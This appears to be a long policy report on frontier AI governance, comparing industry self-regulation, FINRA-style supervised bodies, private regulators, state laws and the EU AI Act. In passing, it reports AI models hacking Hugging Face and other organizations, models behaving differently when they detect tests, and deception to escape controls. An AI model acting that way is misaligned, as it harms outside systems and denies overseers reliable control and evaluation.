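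Such a limit needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p_i to the word or piece of a word that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over N positions is

exp(−(1/N)·Σ ln p_i).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and, unlike many tests of ability, has no maximum score that models soon reach.

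Anthropic replied four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In it, co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could make a model less confident without changing which word it ranks first. If the probability it gives the right word falls from one half to one quarter, perplexity doubles from 2 to 4, though the model may be just as capable as before.

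Jared Kaplan also warned that the measure would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at finding security flaws without making it better at predicting text. Companies that had reached the limit on perplexity would therefore have a strong reason to do more of it.

The exchange is good evidence that developers know their models best. Within a week, one company had proposed a rule, and a rival had tested it on its own models and explained how companies would get around it. Few regulators could have done that. But the two companies have not agreed on a better measure, and they may need a government's permission to adopt one together.

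### Penalties, outsiders and small rivals

Bill Gates and other critics say that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Their most obvious complaint is that a company can break its word without paying a fine. Companies can answer that customers and investors will punish them instead. Basu reported that Huang said at the White House, "Safety is how trust is earned". Customers can punish only the failures they hear about, so this answer would be stronger if the companies published their audits. A broken promise can also help a victim show in court that a company was careless. The evidence is mixed on whether reputation has been enough to make companies keep earlier promises.

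A company can also stay out of the accord, which does not bind Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. A company that refuses to sign can save the cost of the controls while it benefits from the public's greater trust in AI. Supporters can reply that the signers build many of the most capable models, so their rules cover much of the danger at any given time. That protection weakens as other developers catch up. Gavoor's idea of linking government contracts to industry standards would give some of those developers a reason to join, but not those that don't want to sell to the US government.

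Small companies have the opposite worry, that the largest companies will write rules only large companies can afford to follow. If an internal team and an auditor together cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 40% of the revenue of a startup that earns $50 million. Companies also cannot prepare for rules they have not seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some smaller developers were already unhappy in August, when the government kept its voluntary testing framework private after meeting with the industry's major players.

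Industry bodies have misused safety standards against competitors before. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a fire safety association's meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code, which many states and cities adopted as law. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust claims.

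The large companies can point out that the accord covers only those who train and deploy frontier models, which few small companies can afford to do. They can also argue that common standards help small developers, who would otherwise have to invent their own. The startup AIUC, for example, has published a framework for AI safety audits, developed with several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives from large businesses. These replies are convincing as long as the rules are public and apply only above a high threshold. If a standards body later lowered that threshold, small companies would have little say unless they had seats on its board.

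Google, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to accept part of the criticism. They first asked for a body with federal oversight, and settled for one without it when the administration could not agree.

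## The case for an industry body supervised by government

Under the plan that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic settled for, a developer could refuse to join the new body, and no government agency could overrule the body. With a supervised self-regulatory organization, the law would require every frontier developer to join, and a government agency would approve the organization's rules and could set aside its penalties.

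In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) argues that an industry body supervised by government would combine the industry's knowledge and speed with public authority. Fees from developers could pay for salaries that a government agency cannot offer. Careful companies would also stop losing customers to careless ones, because all would have to follow the same rules.

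In the earlier example of six companies that adopt costly controls, a company gained $120 million by dropping out. A fine of more than $120 million would make dropping out unprofitable if the body caught every offender. If it caught half of them, the fine would have to exceed $240 million.

A law could also remove most of the antitrust risk. FINRA can hold competing firms to common standards because Congress wrote the arrangement into a statute, and Thomas wants the same protection for AI developers.

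### How FINRA works

A firm that wants to do securities business with the US public has to register with FINRA. According to FINRA, it had 3,184 member firms in 2025, with about 640,000 registered representatives. Because the representatives are registered too, FINRA can punish individuals as well as firms.

Member firms pay most of FINRA's costs. Its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating revenue of $1.62 billion, about two thirds of it from charges based on each firm's revenue, trading volume and number of registered staff. Another quarter comes from fees for services such as registration and exams, and the rest mainly from stock exchanges that hire FINRA to monitor trading. Because a formula sets the main charges, a firm cannot cut its payment after an unwelcome inspection. The budget also assumes no income from fines, so FINRA does not need to fine anyone to cover its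 costs.

The 22 seats on FINRA's board go to 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer, but past relationships are allowed. In August 2026 the public governors included a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired Morgan Stanley executive and two former officials of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA.

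FINRA staff draft a rule, estimate its economic effects and consult committees that include member firms. The board can then ask for public comments, usually for one or two months, or send the proposal straight to the SEC. The SEC publishes it and normally takes comments for 21 days.

The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* gives the SEC 45 days to approve a rule proposed by FINRA, reject it or open proceedings. The SEC can extend this to 90 days, and proceedings can bring the total to 240. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. Some changes, such as new fees and interpretations of existing rules, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them on its own initiative.

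FINRA then checks whether firms comply. Its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists 970 examinations of firms chosen by risk, and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations opened for a specific cause. In 2025, FINRA expelled one firm, suspended four and barred 187 people from the industry. Its *Key Statistics* show 19 firms expelled over the previous five years.

A firm can appeal a penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty that is excessive or needlessly restricts competition. It can also discipline FINRA itself by limiting its activities, removing its officers or revoking its registration.

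### One model, from test to release

In Thomas's April proposal, Congress would create a supervising agency and require developers above a certain size to join the self-regulatory organization, which would be the Frontier Model Forum. Members would fund it through fees, and each would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors.

Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set limit on the Forum's test for biological risk. The developer must then run further safety tests and send the Forum the results before release. It can release the model if the results are good enough, and otherwise has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

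A developer that released the model without finishing this process would face a fine and a suspension of the model, both with the force of federal law. It could appeal, as a broker-dealer can. If the Forum did nothing, perhaps because its members did not want to set a precedent, the supervising agency could sue to have the model suspended.

Suspension would work only for a model that runs on computers the developer controls, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

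*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) revised the plan in July. The body would still test models before release, including models used only inside a company, and could order extra tests or closer monitoring. But the agency would handle violations serious enough for a large fine or a suspension after release. In the biological-risk example, the agency, not the Forum, would therefore suspend the model.

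The revised board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors, and the members would elect the industry governors together. If each of 12 members kept its own seat, the board would need at least 26 governors to have that independent majority. Thomas also wants the agency to decide which developers must join, starting with those that train models using at least 10^26 operations, because existing members would have an incentive to set membership rules that favor themselves.

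An industry body might write only the few rules the law required and then stop. Thomas would let the agency ask the body for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the response was inadequate. The companies would usually prefer to write the rule themselves, which gives them a reason to do it properly.

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Cloud companies could offer a foreign model in the United States only after the body had certified that version. The agency would keep a register of freely downloadable models that had passed its tests, and businesses could use a downloadable model only if it was on the register. Thomas accepts that a determined individual could still get hold of an unregistered model.

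### Hassabis, Google and the Council on Foreign Relations

The idea gained powerful supporters over the summer. Thomas reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a FINRA-style regulator under the SEC. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version in July 2026.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every three months and eventually write its own, which developers would not see in advance and so could not train their models to pass.

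Membership would depend on a model's scores on benchmarks that the body chose, so startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Benchmark scores measure danger more directly than computing power does, but choosing the benchmarks would let the body choose its own members, which Thomas wants to avoid.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) emphasizes that the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. If it tried this during the voluntary stage, the companies would face the antitrust problem that Gavoor describes. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, which allows some agreements among competitors, to protect an early version of the body until Congress acts.

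Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, that would start with milder requirements. A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Before releasing a materially new model, it would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Auditors would check once a year whether the company had followed its framework and would send the FARO confidential reports.

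*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as certification rather than a government power to block releases. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) calls the audits voluntary, although Google's paper says developers could later have to submit models to audits against common standards. Until then, a company with a weak framework could truthfully attest to following it. Signed statements would be more reliable if the law punished false ones, because executives would then have a personal reason to check that theirs were true.

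Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside tests change little unless companies must fix the problems testers find.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy concentrate on money and access. They would separate three jobs that most proposals give to one body. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe model. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest organizations such as RAND would carry out the evaluations. Each company would sign a single agreement promising several years of funding and access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

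Funding from outside the industry may be hard to find, since much of the philanthropic money for AI safety depends on the share prices of AI companies. Taxpayers would probably have to pay for the standards, which should cost much less than testing.

Nguyen and colleagues also want rules for handling secret findings to be in place before the body has any. The public might see a model's rating, while the developer would see the detailed results and officials with security clearance would see the most dangerous details. Because models keep changing, Nguyen and colleagues would have the body certify a company's testing and monitoring instead of a single test result.

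| Design | Must developers join? | Who pays? | Who can block a release? | Who has the last word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Yes, above a certain size | Developers, through fees | The body, or the agency through a court | The agency, subject to the courts |
| Thomas, July | Yes, from 10^26 operations | Computing providers, through a levy | The body before release; the agency can suspend a model afterwards | The agency, subject to the courts |
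| Hassabis | Not at first; later a model must pass to enter the US market | Mostly the industry | Nobody at first; later the body, by failing a model | Unclear, beyond federal oversight |
| Google | Apparently, once they have a frontier model | The industry | Nobody explicitly; developers attest | Probably the supervising agency |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Left open | Others for standards; companies for most of the rest | Left open | Left open |

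Compulsory membership matters because the companies disagree. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta rejects review before release and says the United States could lose its lead after even a month's delay. If Meta could refuse to join the body, its competitors would still face the problem Thomas wants to solve. Hassabis's version would eventually bind Meta, but only after a voluntary stage of unknown length.

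### Competing private regulators

In Hadfield and Clark's proposal for regulatory markets, developers would choose among several licensed private regulators instead of joining one body. Regulators would have a reason to find cheaper and better tests to win clients, and developers would not write their own rules.

Thomas objects that the government could check the regulators' verdicts only by running its own tests, which would duplicate their work. But the government might need to duplicate only a little of it. Suppose a private regulator could earn an extra $20 million by passing an unsafe model, and its license were worth $400 million. A 5% chance of losing the license would cancel the gain. If rechecks reliably exposed unsafe models, the government could create that chance by rechecking one approval in 20.

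The small number of developers is a bigger problem. With a dozen frontier companies, a private regulator might have only three or four clients, and one of them could provide most of its income. The government might also hesitate to withdraw the regulator's license if that left several major developers without a regulator.

Under Dean Ball's plan for private governance, the government would certify private bodies that developers could choose to join, and members would be protected from some lawsuits. If one member's failure led the government to decertify the body, all its members would lose that protection, so they would have a reason to watch each other. Thomas points out that the plan also allows small bodies for specialized uses, where few other members could put pressure on a developer. Requiring a minimum number of members would help, but it would also make each body more like a self-regulatory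 organization.

The shield also reduces a company's incentive to spend on safety. In the earlier example of a $5 trillion cyberattack, the company spent $1.4 billion on safety because it stood to lose $400 billion. If a shield removed that entire loss, the company would have no financial reason to spend anything. The private body would have to demand $1.4 billion of equally effective precautions just to keep the public as safe as before. A real shield would probably remove only part of the loss, so the body would have to demand less.

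California's SB 813, which was still pending in April 2026, combines parts of both ideas. A state commission would set standards and license "independent verification organizations", and developers verified by one of these could gain legal protection. Unlike a self-regulatory organization, the commission would give developers no direct part in writing the standards. That reduces the risk of capture, but Thomas thinks the commission would then know too little and react too slowly. Participation would also be voluntary, so a careless company could give up the legal protection to avoid being slowed down by verification.

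### A dozen powerful members

FINRA has thousands of members, and few of them provide a large share of its budget. An AI body might have a dozen. If they paid equal fees, each would provide more than 8% of the budget, and under a formula like FINRA's the largest companies would pay much more than that. Some members also have financial ties to each other. Google owns part of Anthropic, for example, so the two might vote together.

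Thomas's levy on computing providers is meant to weaken this influence by spreading the cost to everyone who uses AI. But some of the largest providers, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, are also frontier developers or their main investors. Thomas also proposes a legal minimum for the levy, which would probably protect the body better because no company could then threaten to cut its budget below that level.

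Thomas expects members to want strict enforcement against their rivals. That is plausible when a rule costs one company much more than another. But companies in a small group that meets regularly can also go easy on each other, each expecting the same treatment in return. The independent governors would have to prevent this. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a board's public members can adopt other priorities as their interests change, even when they outnumber the industry members.

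The small membership has advantages too. An agency can watch 12 companies much more closely than the SEC can watch 3,184, and serious fraud would be harder to hide. But expelling one of 12 frontier developers would disrupt far more customers than expelling a small brokerage, so the body would need penalties it was willing to use, such as delaying a single model.

### Where the analogy with finance fails

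An AI industry body is unlikely to stay private for long, according to an analysis from the Cato Institute. When Congress set up the securities system in 1934, it left stock exchanges considerable freedom. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door but hope never to use it. As gaps in the exchanges' work became clear, Congress gave the SEC more power in 1975 to approve and change their rules. The industry bodies still do much of the daily work, but the SEC increasingly decides what they may do.

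Cato expects the same to happen faster in AI if one body writes standards, inspects companies, judges disputes and blocks releases. Close federal control would bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. On FINRA's timetable, reviewing a new safety rule could take 240 days, or two generations of models if a developer replaces its best model every four months.

Congress could allow technical changes to take effect immediately, as Thomas suggested in April. But securities law mainly allows this for matters such as fees and interpretations, so an AI statute would have to specify which tests and limits the body could change without waiting.

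Cato would instead set up several specialized private bodies. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks might answer to the health department. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum standards for all evaluators. Each agency would understand its own subject, and evaluators could compete to improve their methods.

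This would work best for risks that fall within one agency's field. A general-purpose model can raise both cyber and biological risks, so its developer would need approval from more than one body. No existing agency is the obvious one to handle a model that escapes its developer's control. CAISI would probably have to take on such cases, and it would then need many of the powers that Cato wants to divide.

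### How much power a private body can have

The US Constitution also limits what Congress can hand over to private bodies. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, they can help regulate an industry only if public officials keep control. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes a 2025 Supreme Court decision that allowed a private organization "an advisory role" as long as federal officials had "decision-making authority".

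Courts are now applying that principle to horse racing. Congress had a private authority propose safety and anti-doping rules and enforce them alongside the FTC. In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the authority's rulemaking but struck down its enforcement powers (Thornton, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions Are Unconstitutional*). Congress had by then let the FTC reject the authority's rules (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit*), but the court found that the authority, not the FTC, controlled enforcement. Other appeals courts have disagreed, so the law may depend on where a developer sues. The Fifth Circuit covers Texas, where xAI's owner, SpaceX, has its headquarters.

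FINRA has also had to change. In a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, another appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision (Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024)). The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because it closes the business, which a later review cannot undo. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and FINRA proposed delaying expulsions and similar penalties until the SEC finishes its review, according to FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers*.

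A permanent ban on an AI developer would look much like an expulsion, so the agency would have to review it first. A short suspension of one model is easier to reverse but can still be expensive. If a model brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, a 30-day suspension would cost the company about $2.7 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate. Courts might well want a public official to approve a decision of that size.

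Thomas's July version largely meets this objection by leaving major penalties to the agency, and Cato recommends the same division. But the agency then needs enough experts of its own to judge a suspension quickly, which weakens one of the main reasons for using a private body. Cato suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for these reviews and decide in advance whether a developer may keep a model running with extra safeguards during an appeal.

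Thomas also values the private board because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not remove the board's members. That independence is in tension with the doctrine, because the better Congress protects the board from politicians, the more the courts will want an official who can overrule it, and that official will answer to the president.

### Newcomers

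Large companies might write the rules to suit themselves under this kind of body too. Thomas thinks this risk is less serious in AI than among brokers, because complying costs little compared with the computing that a frontier developer has to buy. Public comment and agency approval would also give newcomers a chance to object before a rule took effect.

The position of small firms in FINRA is a reason for some caution. FINRA's membership recently fell by about 6%, mostly because the number of small firms dropped from 3,048 to 2,832. FINRA lists regulatory costs among the likely reasons, along with the advantages larger firms have in technology and owners' succession plans. Small firms make up 89% of the membership but hold only three of the seven board seats that FINRA assigns by firm size.

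Review delays may burden a new AI developer more than fees. Google can sell its existing models during a 30-day review, while a startup waiting to release its first frontier model may have nothing to sell. The body could reduce this disadvantage by testing a newcomer's model during training. Congress could also let the agency cancel rules that needlessly restrict competition, as the SEC can cancel penalties that do so in finance.

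## The case for rules made and enforced by governments

Companies can refuse to make voluntary commitments or join industry bodies, but they must obey the law in any market where they want to sell. Meta, for example, refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it still has to obey the AI Act, the law behind the code.

A law can also reduce the revenue a company loses by being cautious. Suppose Anthropic held back a model for a month of extra tests, and customers moved a tenth of that month's spending to a rival. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic would lose about $560 million. If every developer had to run the same tests, most of those customers would have no better alternative. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Blair Levin made a similar argument in Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*, calling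 for enforceable standards that apply to everyone, to prevent a "race to the bottom".

A supervised industry body could offer both advantages, since the law would force developers to join. Supporters of direct government rules also argue that the people who bear a risk should decide, through their representatives, how much of it to accept.

### Who decides how much risk to accept

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman's view that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. A developer's engineers may be the best people to estimate the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic, but they can't determine from that expertise whether faster medical research justifies a 1 in 10,000 risk.

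Wheeler argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI companies' decisions need to serve the public interest, but that their directors normally answer to shareholders.

Polls suggest the public wants more caution. Austin cites one in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation and 63% favored pausing AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place. People might answer differently once they saw what they would lose from a pause.

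Letting elected governments set the rules doesn't guarantee that the rules will be strict. Americans elected President Trump, who opposed federal legislation and preferred a voluntary accord. Austin argues that elections are not enough, and that decisions about AI should also be representative, transparent and accountable. The administration's framework for testing new models is unpublished, so it isn't transparent, even though an elected government wrote it.

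### What the laws require

California, New York and the EU have the best-known laws on frontier AI. Illinois has passed one too.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Essentially the same companies | All providers of general-purpose models, with safety duties normally starting at 10^25 operations |
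| Safety duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks and keep models secure |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
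| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the law's revenue threshold is meant to place most of the duties on the largest companies. According to the law firm ZwillGen, these companies' frameworks must describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their systems and control their staff's decisions. The companies must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risks.

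SB 53 makes the promises in a company's framework legally binding. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. But each company still writes its own framework. A company with a vague framework has little to violate, and any company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

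In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that went further than California's law. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended law closely tracks California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. New York did keep one advantage. Its new office can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the state can update some details without passing another law.

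The EU's law is stricter because it requires developers to evaluate the most capable models, whatever their own policies say. A developer can show that it complies by following the code of practice, which requires it to write a safety framework, give the AI Office a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signatories also have to describe how they intend a model to behave, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). A company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, has to find another way to show that it complies with the law.

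The maximum penalties differ greatly. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes, while 3% of its yearly revenue is about $2 billion. In the earlier example of six companies, one gained $120 million by dropping out of costly safety controls. A $2 billion fine would deter that company even if the regulator caught only one offender in 16, but a $1 million fine would not, even if every offender were caught, unless the state could count more than a hundred separate violations. Regulators often impose much less than the maximum.

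### SB 53's first year

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the best-known AI incident of 2026, but California said the hack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 requires a developer to report losing control of a model only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone can easily fall below both thresholds.

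This gap is serious because governments can learn about dangers from incidents that do little damage, before serious harm occurs. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho's newspaper that Newsom should have signed the broader one.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), defends the law's basic approach. It describes a dilemma for governments, which may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims.

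After the law's first year, Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. They call the law a "critical first step" and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Those adoptions show that the law is easy to copy, but they don't show that it has made any model safer.

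Critics think SB 53 mostly lacks the verification that "trust but verify" calls for. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that the state has no systematic way to find out whether companies comply, and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law against ten principles and similarly concludes that companies must disclose their intentions but need not prove that they carry them out. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which creates some risk for a company that lies but almost none for an honest company with poor tests.

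Newsom now wants much stronger rules. A report he commissioned after the summer's incidents recommends that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. It also recommends letting the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom has already signed SB 813, the bill on licensed verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise the proposal for competing private regulators, was one of the report's expert advisers.

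The legislature still has to approve these recommendations. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

### The EU's first cases

The summer's incidents have also tested the EU's law. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's attacks on three other organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

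The Commission could argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. But the AI Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach.

If the exemption covers everything a developer does before release, the Act will miss many of the most dangerous experiments, because developers often test a new model without all its safeguards. If it does not, the Commission will gain some authority over companies' internal work that no US law gives to any regulator. A court may eventually have to decide how far the exemption extends. That would take time, but the ruling would bind every developer in the EU, unlike the outcome of a dispute over a voluntary commitment.

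### Why Anthropic stopped settling for transparency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to favor laws that required little more than disclosure. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless work and missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law, hoping that disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules.

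Amodei now thinks this evidence exists. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities showed that frontier AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. Amodei expects biological risks to follow. The proposal is to treat frontier models like airplanes, which need technical tests and audits before they carry passengers, and to let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Amodei would support stricter rules if models later come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, but would not write those rules yet.

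The case for government rules depends on how well anyone can test a model, because requiring a model to pass an unreliable test does little to protect the public. An aviation regulator can use decades of crash investigations and a good understanding of why wings break. Researchers have nothing comparable for AI, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

### Anthropic's proposed law

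In June, Anthropic (2026) turned the argument into a detailed proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test can cover a startup that uses billions of dollars from investors to build a frontier model before it has customers. California's revenue threshold would not count such a startup as a large developer.

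The rules would deal with four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make any of these worse. A covered developer would have to:

- test its models for all four risks and publish summaries of the results;
- publish and follow a safety framework, name the executive responsible for it, and certify each year that the company complied;
- publish a report on its overall risks at least every six months, including any from substantially riskier models that it uses only internally;
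- describe the tests and risks of a new model when it releases one that is materially more capable or has materially weaker safeguards;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days;
- protect its models from theft and regularly hire or assign people to attack its defenses;
- give a qualified outside evaluator access to its best models and unredacted reports.

Anthropic proposes fines that would grow with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. It doesn't specify a percentage, so it's unclear whether the fines would be closer to the EU's or California's.

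Anthropic proposes several options for letting a government agency block dangerous models. The agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

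The options also include limits on the agency. It might have to sue for every penalty. In an emergency it could issue temporary orders, but these would lapse if a court did not uphold them. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, so that an administration could not use safety rules to punish a critic or help a friend. Another option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the danger.

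That last limit would prevent arbitrary decisions, but it would have a serious drawback. Suppose government biologists discovered that a model could help someone make a virus more contagious, after the developer and the evaluator had both judged the risk to be low. The agency could act only if it showed that the evaluator was unqualified or had lacked time or access. If the evaluation was competent but wrong, the agency could do nothing. This case is plausible, given what governments know from classified intelligence.

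The framework is also weaker than the comparison with airplanes suggests. An airline cannot fly a new type of plane until a regulator certifies it. Under the framework, the developer releases a model when it chooses, and the outside evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report. If reports appear every six months and a developer replaces its best model every four months, a model could be released and replaced without an outside review of any report that covers it. A legislature could fix this by requiring the evaluation before release, though this would cause some delay.

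The framework's definition of a critical safety incident is close to California's, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face hack either. Loss of control again counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape its controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic published the framework a month before OpenAI disclosed the hack. A legislature writing a law now should probably require reports whenever a model gains access to outside systems without permission.

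### States first or Congress first

Anthropic wrote its framework mainly for the federal government. OpenAI has favored having large states first pass matching laws that can later become a national standard. In August 2025, it also asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

New York and California have partly followed this approach, and their laws now largely match. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that New York's new office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. Starting with the states is faster than waiting for Congress and lets other governments learn from the states' mistakes. But when states copy each other's laws, they copy any mistakes in them too. If New York had kept its ban on releasing dangerous models, lawmakers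 could have compared it with California's milder approach.

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the order suggests challenging these laws on several grounds, including that they interfere with interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the laws down or Congress to override them. Congress has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

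Companies reasonably complain about conflicting state rules. If 50 states required 50 different tests, developers would spend money on paperwork that could have gone to safety. So far, though, the state laws on frontier AI are similar, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks. A weak federal law that preempted the states would be a greater danger. If Congress adopted SB 53 as the national maximum, for example, California could not carry out most of Newsom's new recommendations.

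Newsom wants any federal law based on California's framework to be a minimum that states can build on. Anthropic would allow federal law to override state law only if it were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework, and only on the matters that Congress regulated. Developers could still be sued under state law even if they followed the federal rules. Liability would therefore still give them a reason to prevent harm, which a legal shield would weaken.

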